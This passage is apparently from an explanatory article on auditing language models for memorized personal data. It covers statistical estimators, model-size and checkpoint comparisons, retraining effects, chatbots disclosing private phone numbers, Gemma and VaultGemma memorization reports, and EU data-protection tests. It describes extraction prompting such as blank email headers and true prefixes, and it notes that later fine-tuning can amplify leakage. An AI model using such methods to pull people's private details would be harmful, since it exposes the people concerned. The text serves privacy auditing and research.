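Researchers also have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity, and this adds uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\hat\pi^2\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m}+(1-\hat\pi)^2\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{r}\right],$$

where $m$ is the number of true cases used to measure sensitivity and $r$ is the number of non-cases used to measure specificity. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, a rate of 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the specificity, which rested on a validation study with only 32 people who did not have HIV.

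Suppose the researchers in the invented run measured sensitivity on 200 outputs that contained an address and found three false alarms in 6,000 outputs that didn't. The corrected rate is 0.21%, with an interval of about 0.12% to 0.30%. The formula Lee and colleagues recommend adjusts for small numbers and gives an interval of 0.10% to 0.30%. Those 6,000 outputs contribute nearly as much uncertainty as the run itself.

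Smaller checks are nearly useless for this purpose. If a researcher reads 500 outputs that contain no address and finds no false alarms, then by the rule of three the false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, more than twice the observed rate. Lowering that limit to 0.05% requires 6,000 such outputs with no false alarms.

Reading the 60 hits is much quicker. If 48 of them are correct and the sensitivity is 0.9, the estimate is 48 / 0.9, or about 53 outputs, which is again 0.21%. This method uses precision instead of specificity, with the advantage that the researchers measure precision on the same outputs they are counting.

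The formula can also give a negative result when the observed rate is lower than the false alarm rate. Edwards and colleagues point out that the assumed error rates are then incompatible with the data. A common solution is to replace the negative value with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it estimates how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. But raising only the negative results makes the average estimate too high. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found this bias in simulations with a true rate of 5% or less and a specificity of 95% or less. Even when the specificity was 99%, the 95% intervals contained a true rate of 1% only about 90% of the time.

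Lucky guesses need a separate correction. In the earlier comparison, subtracting the six addresses outside the training data from the 40 in it gave an estimate of 34 memorized addresses. If the addresses are roughly independent, the standard error of this difference is $\sqrt{40+6}\approx6.8$, so the 95% interval is about 21 to 47.

### Addresses that the run did not reach

The 40 distinct addresses are only those that appeared in this run. How often each one appeared gives some information about how many others the model could write. Suppose 28 addresses appeared once, 8 appeared twice, 2 appeared three times, one appeared four times and one appeared six times, for a total of 60 appearances.

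The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next verified address will be new as the number of addresses seen once divided by the total number of appearances, here 28/60, or 47%. To see why this works, let $r_v$ be the chance that the next verified address is $v$. The chance that it is $v$, and that $v$ did not appear among the first $n$, is $r_v(1-r_v)^n$. As *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, sets out, the expected number of addresses that appear exactly once in $n+1$ draws is

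$$\sum_v (n+1)\,r_v(1-r_v)^n,$$

so dividing by $n+1$ gives the chance of seeing a new address. Strictly, 28/60 therefore refers to the 60th address instead of the 61st, but this makes little difference here.

Of the 25,000 outputs, 60 contained an address. The chance that the next output contains a new one is about 28/25,000, or 0.11%. This is also the estimated combined probability of the 9,960 addresses that never appeared, although any one of them, considered alone, could have a probability of up to 0.012% per output.

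To predict the result of a longer run, researchers can use the Good–Toulmin formula. If $\Phi_i$ addresses appeared exactly $i$ times, the expected number of new addresses in a further run $t$ times as long as the original is

$$U(t)=t\,\Phi_1-t^2\Phi_2+t^3\Phi_3-t^4\Phi_4+\dots$$

For another 25,000 prompts, $t=1$, and the estimate is 28 − 8 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 20 new addresses, for a total of 60. For another 50,000, $t=2$, and the formula gives −40 new addresses, because the powers of $t$ magnify the terms for the few addresses that appeared many times.

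Smoothed versions give these later terms less weight, but they can't extrapolate indefinitely. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) shows that how far they can extrapolate, as a multiple of the sample size $n$, grows only with the logarithm of $n$. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed estimator to predict how many theorems a language model knows, and extrapolates from 100,000 queries to 100 times as many. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is only about 11.5, so that prediction is probably much less reliable than one for a few times as many queries.

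The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the total number of addresses that the model could write under the same conditions:

$$40+\frac{\Phi_1^2}{2\Phi_2}=40+\frac{28^2}{2\times8}=89.$$

This bound is uncertain because it depends on how many addresses appeared twice, and only 8 did. If 5 had, with the other two numbers unchanged, the bound would be 118. If 12 had, it would be 73.

Researchers should not use an ordinary bootstrap for the distinct count. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the original outputs, and with them many of the addresses that appeared only once. In this example, an average resample would contain fewer than 30 distinct addresses, so the interval would be far too low.

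### How extrapolation worked on real models

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know how much training text a model would reveal if they could query it forever. They considered mark-and-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. A researcher catches, marks and releases $N$ fish, later catches $K$ fish, finds that $L$ of these are marked, and estimates the population as $NK/L$. In the invented run described earlier, each half produced 25 distinct addresses, and 10 appeared in both halves, so this method would estimate a total of 25 × 25 / 10, or about 63 addresses.

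The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model is much more likely to write some strings than others. Suppose a model writes ten common addresses in every half-run and can also write 1,000 rare ones, each with a 1.5% chance of appearing in a given half. Each half will again contain about 25 addresses, and about ten will appear in both. The estimate will still be about 63, although the model can write 1,010 addresses.

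Nasr and colleagues instead applied Good–Turing repeatedly. They estimated the chance that the next memorized string would be new, drew a simulated result with that probability, and updated the counts before estimating again. The table shows their estimates for two models, based on the first billion tokens from each. The paper refers to GPT-J as GPT-Neo 6B.

| Distinct 50-token strings | GPT-J | Pythia 1.4B |
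|---|---:|---:|
| Found in one billion tokens | 591,475 | 811,384 |
| Chao1 estimate | 2,290,163 | 2,410,939 |
| Repeated Good–Turing estimate | 3,564,957 | 4,366,732 |

Good–Turing came closer than Chao1 and two other estimators, but the longer GPT-J run produced 30 million distinct strings, more than eight times its estimate. The first billion tokens probably contained too little information about the very rare strings, which make up most of the total.

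The estimates also ranked the models in the wrong order. All four methods predicted a higher total for Pythia 1.4B than for GPT-J, but GPT-J's total later overtook Pythia's. The paper reports that this happened at 60 billion queries, which probably means tokens, since the whole GPT-J run was about 500 billion tokens.

The data showed an early sign of this. Pythia 1.4B produced memorized text about twice as often as GPT-J, but more of it was repetition. In the first billion tokens, Pythia produced about 179,000 distinct strings per million memorized tokens, compared with 269,000 for GPT-J. When Nasr and colleagues plotted distinct strings against all memorized strings instead of all generated text, GPT-J had more distinct strings at every point.

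The researchers were even more cautious about ChatGPT, from which they had extracted just over 10,000 memorized examples. Good–Turing gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct strings, but they called this "likely an exceptionally poor estimate" because the estimate for GPT-J had stabilized only after about 500 million examples. Assuming that ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-J, they estimated hundreds of millions of strings. That figure depends heavily on the assumption, since the two models differed in training and in the prompts used to extract the text.

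## Comparing models, checkpoints and training sets

Researchers often want to know whether one model repeats more personal information than another, or whether changing the training data made a model safer. A comparison can be more reliable than either model's count alone, because some errors affect both counts in the same way.

### What to keep the same

To compare two models fairly, researchers should use the same prompts, decoding settings, number and length of outputs, and detector. The right reference set depends on the question. Suppose model A's training data has 10,000 addresses, and model B's has those plus another 10,000. Checking each model against its own list shows which one exposes more people. To find out whether model B exposes more of the original 10,000 people, researchers should check both models against the shorter list.

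Some errors cancel when the same software checks both models. Suppose model A writes addresses from the list in 100 outputs and model B in 200, and the software finds 80% of them for both models. The counts are 80 and 160, so the ratio is still 2, but the difference falls from 100 to 80. If the software instead finds all of them and adds 20 false alarms to each count, the difference is still 100, but the ratio falls to about 1.8.

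Errors that differ between the models, such as the recall differences described earlier, do not cancel out when the models are compared. One model may also be better at guessing addresses, and prompts from Wikipedia may suit a model trained mostly on encyclopedic text.

Using the same prompts also allows a paired test. Suppose model A writes a verified address for 60 of 25,000 prompts, and model B for 85. If the two runs were separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about $\sqrt{60+85}\approx12$ prompts. The z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error, would be 25/12, or 2.1, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

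Now suppose that 40 prompts produced an address from both models. Those prompts don't help to show which model repeats more. That leaves $b=20$ prompts where only model A wrote an address and $c=45$ where only model B did, so

$$z=\frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{25}{\sqrt{65}}=3.1.$$

This calculation is McNemar's test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general, and Miller calls the reduction in variance "free" because it takes no extra computing. But with random web prompts and top-k sampling, two models may rarely succeed on the same prompts. If they never did, the paired z-score would be 2.1 again.

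A paired test accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. It can't show whether a change to the training data caused the difference, because two models trained on identical data can also differ. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers filtered memorized sequences out of the training data, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch five times, and counted the sequences it could still complete. The count was fairly stable across the five runs, but the runs shared only a modest fraction of the sequences. One training run may therefore give a fair estimate of how many addresses a model reveals, but a model retrained on the same data may reveal the addresses of largely different people.

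### Larger models

The Pythia models are well suited to comparing sizes because they were trained on the same data in the same order. The table combines two tests of these models. Makhlouf and colleagues counted distinct verified email addresses per run with blank headers, and Subramani and colleagues counted how many of 214 addresses each model completed from the true prefix.

| Parameters | Blank header, addresses per run | True prefix, completed out of 214 |
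|---|---:|---:|
| 70 million | 1 ± 4 | Not tested |
| 160 million | 6 ± 5 | 5 (2.3%) |
| 410 million | 88 ± 17 | 18 (8.4%) |
| 1 billion | Not tested | 27 (12.6%) |
| 1.4 billion | 263 ± 45 | 35 (16.4%) |
| 2.8 billion | Not tested | 42 (19.6%) |
| 6.9 billion | Not tested | 42 (19.6%) |

Both tests show a clear increase, but its size depends on the prompt. Between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the count grows about 44-fold with blank headers and sevenfold with true prefixes. The 44-fold figure is very uncertain, because the smaller model's count of 6 could easily have been 3 or 10. The difference between the prompts may still be real, since a true prefix gives a small model hints that a blank header does not.

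Subramani and colleagues found no trend for phone numbers, as models of every size completed between one and three of 61 ordinary numbers. Makhlouf and colleagues found an increase from 15 to 90 phone numbers per run over the same range of sizes as before, so the sample of 61 was probably too small to show the trend.

Larger models may also be better at guessing. Luo and colleagues got 111, 364 and 527 correct email addresses from multilingual models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. For all three models, successful prompts already contained about 90% of the answer on average. With the name templates, the smallest model gave 187 correct addresses, compared with 114 and 172 for the larger two, though it belongs to an older model family.

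Model size predicts extraction less reliably after fine-tuning. When Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on text with personal details, extraction rose most for the 3-billion-parameter model, followed by the 1-billion and then the 8-billion. Among Gemma 3 models, it rose more for the 1-billion version than for the two larger ones.

An audit of a small model therefore can't replace an audit of a larger model trained on the same data. A developer who tested only the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would find about six addresses per run and might wrongly conclude that the training data was safe to use.

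### Repeated addresses

As reported earlier, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered far more of the email addresses that occurred often in the training data. The full breakdown shows that the rate stayed below 1% for addresses with up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply:

| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
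| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The 20% of addresses that occurred at least 14 times made up 83% of those recovered. Researchers who audit a model should therefore report the recovery rate separately for each group.

Repetition may not have caused the whole increase. People whose addresses recur in the Enron archive probably wrote and received the most email. Their addresses may also more often follow the company's standard format or appear directly after "From:", so a blank "From:" header would prompt the model for them.

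Szep and colleagues found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variance in whether their fine-tuned models revealed a detail, though repetition could still have a strong average effect. Makhlouf and colleagues generated 315,000 outputs, and even among addresses that occurred at least 50 times, about 73% never appeared in any of them.

### Addresses that appear at a later checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B's average similarity score changed little between a checkpoint halfway through training and the final model. However, the average can stay stable even when the model reveals different addresses.

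Borkar and colleagues tracked individual addresses by running their extraction test on successive checkpoints with greedy decoding. They use four categories:

- **Immediate:** the model produces the address at the first checkpoint after training on it.
- **Retained:** it produced the address at the previous checkpoint and still does.
- **Forgotten:** it produced the address at the previous checkpoint but no longer does.
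- **Assisted:** it did not produce the address at first but does at a later checkpoint.

Late in training, assisted memorization was about three times as common as immediate memorization. Some forgotten addresses also came back.

The researchers repeated the later training without any text that contained the names in the 177 assisted addresses, and all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing.

By contrast, assisted addresses still became extractable in 36% of trials when the later text was entirely different. Removing the overlapping names seems to matter more than changing the text in general, though the 36% comes from only four addresses with seven trials each. A better test would be to repeat the main experiment with the same amount of unrelated text removed.

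The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell assisted addresses from others with the same first name. It had 94% precision and 87% recall, and it relied mainly on how many pairs of adjacent tokens from the address appeared in the later training text.

Greedy decoding may make the changes look more sudden than they are. If the probability of an address's first token rises from 0.49 to 0.51, greedy decoding goes from never choosing it to always choosing it. Calculating the probability of each address at every checkpoint would show which ones were already close to appearing.

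The overlapping names may still have worked partly by helping the models guess. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports an experiment that controlled for this. The researchers further trained three models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, by rewarding correct answers to factual questions that contained no personal information. The models then revealed more Enron addresses from their original training data, but no decoy addresses, which were absent from their training data. This is good evidence that later training can expose memorized addresses even when it is unrelated to the people concerned. The models' reasoning ability and tendency to refuse requests stayed largely the same, so ordinary pre-release tests would not have revealed the problem.

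A clean audit of a final model applies only to that checkpoint. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) also warns that low direct recovery does not mean the information has been deleted. Anyone who fine-tunes the model later needs to repeat the audit and search for addresses from both the original training data and the new data.

### Adding other people's addresses

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on increasing numbers of addresses, and the results show how adding some people's data affects others. With top-k sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them. The number extracted rose about fivefold while the number of training addresses only doubled, so the share extracted was about 2.5 times as high. With greedy decoding, the number extracted rose roughly in proportion to the number of training addresses or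 more slowly.

Training on more addresses also affected the people already in the data. The number of addresses revealed from the first 10% increased by up to 7.5 times. The researchers made 45 comparisons between a model and one trained on more addresses, counting only the addresses that both had seen. The model trained on more addresses revealed more of them in 41 cases.

The paper gives a probability below 1 in 100 million that chance alone would produce this result. That calculation treats the 45 comparisons as independent, but they involve only ten models, so one model that happened to reveal a lot would affect nine comparisons. The direction of the effect is convincing, but the stated probability is much too small.

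The models trained on more addresses also wrote more email addresses of all kinds, so every address had more chances to appear, whether memorized or guessed. Measuring the probability of each address after its own prefix would help show whether the models had memorized the existing addresses more strongly.

The people concerned are more exposed in either case. An audit done before a developer adds new data can understate the risk to people whose own data has not changed.

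### Removing addresses and retraining

Removing the addresses that an audit finds can expose other addresses, as happened in the repeated rounds of removal and retraining described earlier. New addresses also appeared when Borkar and colleagues removed a random 10% of the addresses instead of the extracted ones.

Retraining alone can change the results, so the researchers trained five more models without removing anything. The models trained after the researchers removed either the extracted addresses or random ones revealed more unique addresses than all five.

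The test has only five controls. If it compared one removal model of each kind with them, and removal had no effect, a given removal model would score higher than all five controls one time in six. Both removal models would do so one time in 21. That result is therefore moderate evidence of an effect, and more retrained models would strengthen it.

The newly exposed addresses were already more predictable to the original model than addresses that no model ever generated, and about as predictable as those the original model had generated. Borkar and colleagues suggest that they had been just below the threshold for extraction. Researchers had earlier found a similar pattern in image classifiers and named it the onion effect, because removing one layer exposes the next.

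A list of extracted addresses is therefore a poor guide to who is at risk. A developer who deletes those addresses from the training data should audit the retrained model with both old and new prompts, and check whether it still writes the deleted addresses. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a model could still complete a substantial number of 1,000 sequences that researchers had removed from its training data.

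### Inserting text a chosen number of times

Most of these comparisons leave some doubt about whether repetition is the cause, because repeated addresses differ from rare ones in other ways. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Hubble* by randomizing how often each text appears in the training data.

The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch. In each pair, the standard model learned from ordinary web text, and the perturbed model learned from nearly the same text with book passages, test questions and fictional biographies inserted. The main set has eight models, covering every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and standard or perturbed data. For most kinds of inserted text, the researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also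 removed 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions, so that the copy counts would be accurate.

The biographies that appear zero times are non-member controls from the same source as the others. The perturbed models have learned the format, so they predict even unseen biographies better than the standard models do. If $a_d$ is a model's accuracy on details from biographies that appear $d$ times, then $a_d-a_0$ estimates how much training on the copies raised accuracy.

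The next table shows how well a model's loss separates inserted biographies from unseen ones. The score is the chance that a random inserted biography has a lower loss than a random unseen one, so 0.5 means no detectable memorization. All three models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Perturbed, 1 billion parameters | Perturbed, 8 billion parameters | Standard, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
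| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The standard model stays close to 0.5 because it never saw any of the biographies. The perturbed models' scores rise with the number of copies, and the larger model needs fewer copies to reach the same score. Because the repeated biographies were chosen at random, the differences between rows are much better evidence than the Enron figures that repetition causes memorization.

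A model with a low loss may still not write out a detail, so Wei and colleagues also tested the details directly. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right email address from 15 similar candidates 86% of the time for highly duplicated biographies. For most details, success depended heavily on the prompt, and giving only the person's name usually worked much less well than giving the rest of the biography.

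The same number of copies led to less memorization when the model trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. An audit should therefore report the size of the training data along with the number of copies. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text with more training data, but this works only if the extra data doesn't contain more copies of that text. A developer who collects five times as many web pages may also collect more pages that list the same person's address.

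In another set of 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization of them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained with copies spread throughout. The researchers therefore recommend placing sensitive text early in training.

The experiments on later training are a reason to be cautious about that advice, because an address that a final model doesn't reveal may reappear after fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues say their own tests give lower bounds on what a model has memorized. To test whether the biographical details are gone or only harder to extract, researchers could take the models trained on the biographies early in training and fine-tune them on new text that includes some of the same names.

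## Measuring deployed chat models and reading developers' reports

Nearly all the counts so far come from base models whose training data researchers could search, but most people use chat products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A chat product responds to the user's text rather than continuing it, and it may refuse a request. It may also search the web before answering, and a filter may remove part of the answer before the user sees it. The developer usually keeps the training data secret. Researchers can still follow the same procedure, but they have to change most of the steps and can conclude less from the results.

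### Adapting the steps

A chat model that receives ten random tokens from a web page will often reply only with a request for clarification. Researchers can instead use a sample of real user messages, or write ordinary requests that call for contact details, such as a question about a shop's customer service number. The written requests produce more cases of repeated personal information per thousand prompts but don't represent average use well, so researchers should report the two sets of results separately.

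Web search should be off, which is usually easier to arrange through the developer's API than in the consumer app. Each request should also start a new conversation on an account with no saved memory, because some products add details from earlier chats to the prompt. If search has to stay on, the result measures how often the product gives out personal details from any source, not just the training data. Running the same prompts with search on and off helps identify the source, since a detail that appears only with search on probably came from a retrieved web page.

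Refusals need their own count. In this invented example, researchers send the same 10,000 requests to two versions of a product.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Blocked by a filter | 500 | 500 |
| Answered | 7,500 | 3,500 |
| Answers with an address found on the web | 15 | 7 |
| Share of all requests | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Share of answers | 0.20% | 0.20% |

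Version 2 outputs about half as many addresses, which benefits the people concerned. But when it does answer, its responses contain addresses as often as version 1's did. The improvement therefore probably comes from the extra refusals, and the model may have memorized as much as before. Chat models that rarely repeated memorized text under ordinary prompts have sometimes still contained it.

Researchers testing a deployed chat model see only the output that passes its filters. The rate they measure therefore describes the whole product on the day of the test, including its filters and any hidden instructions. The developer can change all of these without notice, so the write-up should include the test date and the exact model version.

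Researchers have to do the lookup in a public collection of web text instead of the training data, with the limits described earlier. They cannot measure the share recovered or the completion rate, because nobody outside the company knows which pages the model learned from. They can still control for guessing by using addresses that first appeared after the training data ends.

### Private phone numbers in chatbot answers

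In mid-March 2026, a stranger sent a WhatsApp message to Daniel Abraham, a software engineer in Israel, asking for help with an account at the payment app PayBox. The stranger had a screenshot in which Gemini gave Abraham's private number as PayBox's support line. Abraham does not work for PayBox, which has no support on WhatsApp. Eileen Guo reported the case in MIT Technology Review in May, and Monitor published a Slovene translation, *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (2026).

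Abraham then asked Gemini how to contact PayBox and got somebody else's WhatsApp number. When Guo asked, she got the number of a credit card company that works with PayBox. Three people's requests produced three wrong numbers, so a single test could easily have missed the one Abraham got.

Abraham searched for his own number and found that someone had posted it in 2015 on a local site similar to Quora. The post is weaker evidence that Gemini had memorized the number than it seems. If Gemini repeated or retrieved the number, it must have been written down somewhere, but a number Gemini invented could also be online by coincidence. If one private number in four were online, finding Abraham's would multiply the odds of repetition or retrieval, relative to invention, by four. The post also doesn't show whether Gemini repeated the number or retrieved it, because the software could have read the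 page in March.

In the Spanish case described at the start, by contrast, an ordinary web search did not find Fernando's number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports this, and adds that Google called the answers a possible hallucination. But Elia's *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (2026) reports that Fernando has had the number only since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. A business directory could have listed the number years ago, been copied into the training data, and since disappeared from the web.

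Experts disagree about the case too. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the number appeared next to businesses on some web pages. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated it even if no such page existed, since they write some strings of digits much more often than others.

Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, which allows about 200 million of them. If chatbots picked invented numbers uniformly at random from that range, and every invented number led to a call or message, then after 70 million such answers each number would have come up 0.35 times on average, and there would be a roughly even chance that somebody in Spain had been contacted eight times. It is hard to believe that there were 70 million misdirected messages in three months, so uniform guessing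 is a poor explanation. Hernández-Orallo's explanation remains possible, but it requires a strong preference for these particular digits, apparently in two companies' models, since one of the contacts came through ChatGPT. Models that learned from similar text might share such a preference, but they might also have learned the number from the same page.

Researchers could narrow this down by asking the same model version the original questions several hundred times with search off. If Fernando's number never appeared, retrieval would be the most likely explanation. If it did appear, they could compare how often it came up with how often close neighbors did, such as numbers that differ only in the last two digits. A model that has memorized the number should produce it far more often than the neighbors, whereas one that favors certain patterns should also produce several of the neighbors fairly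 often. The screenshots in the press reports cannot replace this test, and the model version from August may no longer be available.

The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and got a correct number or none at all. Guo quotes figures from DeleteMe, a company that removes personal details from the web. Its customers' queries about generative AI rose by 400% in seven months, to several thousand. Of these, 55% were about ChatGPT, 20% about Gemini and 15% about Claude. These shares depend heavily on how many people use each product, and the increase may partly reflect publicity. The queries also combine cases of correct details about the customer with cases of plausible but wrong details about someone else.

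Systematic research may eventually give better numbers. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others.

Counting phone numbers also leaves out the harm to the people who contact them. Pérez Colomé reports that one woman sent Fernando a message about a gynecological treatment she wanted, along with her name and profile picture.

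### What Gemma 3's zero covers

Developers have their own training data, so they can run tests that outsiders can't. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) includes one such test for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. The team sampled passages from across the training data, gave each model 50 tokens from a passage, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. An output counted as exactly memorized if every token matched and as approximately memorized if it differed by at most 10%. Google's Sensitive Data Protection service found no personal information in the memorized outputs of any Gemma 3 model.

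The service applies broad rules and ignores context, so the team expected many false alarms. Zero detections are therefore reassuring about the text it searched. But a large amount of ordinary prose would probably have set off a few false alarms, so the result may also mean that there was little text to search, or that most of it was code or licences.

The detector searched only outputs already identified as memorized, so the strength of its zero result depends on how many there were. The team charts memorization rates but doesn't give that number. If a million prefixes led to 500 memorized outputs and the detector found no personal information in them, then by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of memorized outputs could still contain some, at 95% confidence. With only 50 memorized outputs, the limit would be about 6%.

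Dividing by a million instead would give a limit of 0.0003%, 2,000 times lower than 0.6%. That would be the wrong limit for how often the model's outputs contain personal information, because nobody searched the other 999,500 outputs. A million is the right denominator only for the much narrower event that the model, given a prefix, produces a near-complete copy of the next 50 tokens and the copy contains personal information.

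A set of 500 memorized outputs would probably include few email addresses, if any. Subramani and colleagues estimated that the Pile contains one email address per 30,000 tokens. At that density, about one 50-token ending in 600 would contain the start of an address. Even if the model memorized those endings as readily as any others, 500 memorized outputs would include 0.8 addresses on average, and the chance of finding none would be above 40%. Google also removed certain personal information from the training data, which lowers the expected number further.

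An address can reach the detector only as part of a longer copied passage, such as a repeated signature. An address alone is too short to pass a 50-token match, even one that allows a 10% difference.

The approximate rule can also count wrong phone numbers as memorized. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so an output could differ from the original only in five digits of a phone number and still meet the rule. The detector would then flag a number that belongs to somebody else. This matters because the team found roughly 24 times as much approximate as exact memorization.

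The team carefully limits its claim of a low rate of personal data to "outputs classified as memorization". Without that qualifier, the claim would be much broader. The team also does not say whether it tested the base models or the chat versions.

### VaultGemma and the million prefixes

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test on roughly a million training passages, each split into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token ending. The researchers detected no exact or approximate memorization in the one-billion-parameter model.

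A million is the right denominator here because the claim is about memorized passages and the researchers checked every output for a match. The limit is about three in a million. If a dataset of 13 trillion tokens were cut into 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, that limit would still allow 390,000 memorized passages. This conversion is rough because the researchers spread their sample across different sources, so the correct figure would need weights.

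The result doesn't support a separate claim about personal information. The paper doesn't describe a search for it, and the method used for Gemma 3, which searches memorized outputs, would have had none to search.

The training method provides better evidence about lone addresses. VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the model. An example here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. For any event $E$, such as the model writing a particular address during a test, the guarantee is

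$$P(E\mid\text{sequence included})\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(E\mid\text{sequence left out})+\delta,$$

with $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$. Apart from the tiny $\delta$, training on a sequence that contains the only copy of an address can make the model at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to write it. This holds for ten tokens as much as for fifty, and for any prompt.

The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If the address is in $k$ sequences, the factor becomes $e^{2k}$, which is about 55 for two sequences and 1.2 million for seven, and the $\delta$ term also grows. Seven is realistic because the developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate example under the guarantee. The actual increase may be far smaller than these limits, but the guarantee provides very little assurance for an address that appears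 on many pages, so tests are needed to measure the risk.

Adding differential privacy only when fine-tuning a finished model doesn't protect training data as well as using it throughout training. *VaultGemma* warns that the model keeps anything it memorized earlier. However, full private training lowers performance. On standard tests, the VaultGemma model performed about as well as non-private models from roughly five years before.

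### How regulators use the evidence

In the European Union, such tests can help decide whether data protection law applies to a model at all. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, so a developer may want to argue that its model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this argument in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities should judge each claim of anonymity case by case.

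Mondaq's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Personal Data Processing Relating to AI Model Development* summarizes the test's two parts. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, directly or probabilistically, and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant. Measurements that use true prefixes or calculated probabilities mostly address the first part, while those that use random or ordinary prompts mostly address the second. The EDPB set no numerical threshold. If a run of 25,000 outputs finds nothing, the true rate could still be 0.012%, and an authority would have to decide whether that is insignificant for a product that writes millions of answers a day.

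IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that the assessment must also consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or another person to identify someone. An audit that used only ordinary requests to a chat product would therefore miss many of these means, especially if anyone can download the model and fine-tune it.

Slides from the EDPB's secretariat (2025) list regurgitation as one of several tests. Another is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model that never writes out a personal detail can still fail that test. The slides also mention audits, documentation, and how the developer selected and prepared the data.

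Under newer guidance, whether a model is anonymous may depend on who has access to it. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft takes a "relative" approach, in which the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If authorities apply the same reasoning to language models, a model might be anonymous for a company that can only send it questions, but not for the developer, who has the training data and can prompt with true prefixes. A report would then need to test what each party can do.

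A low count does not show whether the developer was allowed to collect the data. The EDPB has separate guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, and according to a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, the GDPR applies to scraping that involves collecting or storing personal data. It applies even if the finished model never repeats any of that data.

The source of a number can also matter legally. The EDPB's test for anonymity concerns people whose data went into the model, so Fernando's case counts against Gemini under that test only if his number was in the training data. Petrini says he can use his GDPR rights to ask Google and OpenAI to remove it. If the models invented the number, there is no page to delete from the training data, and the companies would have to block the number in the models' answers instead.
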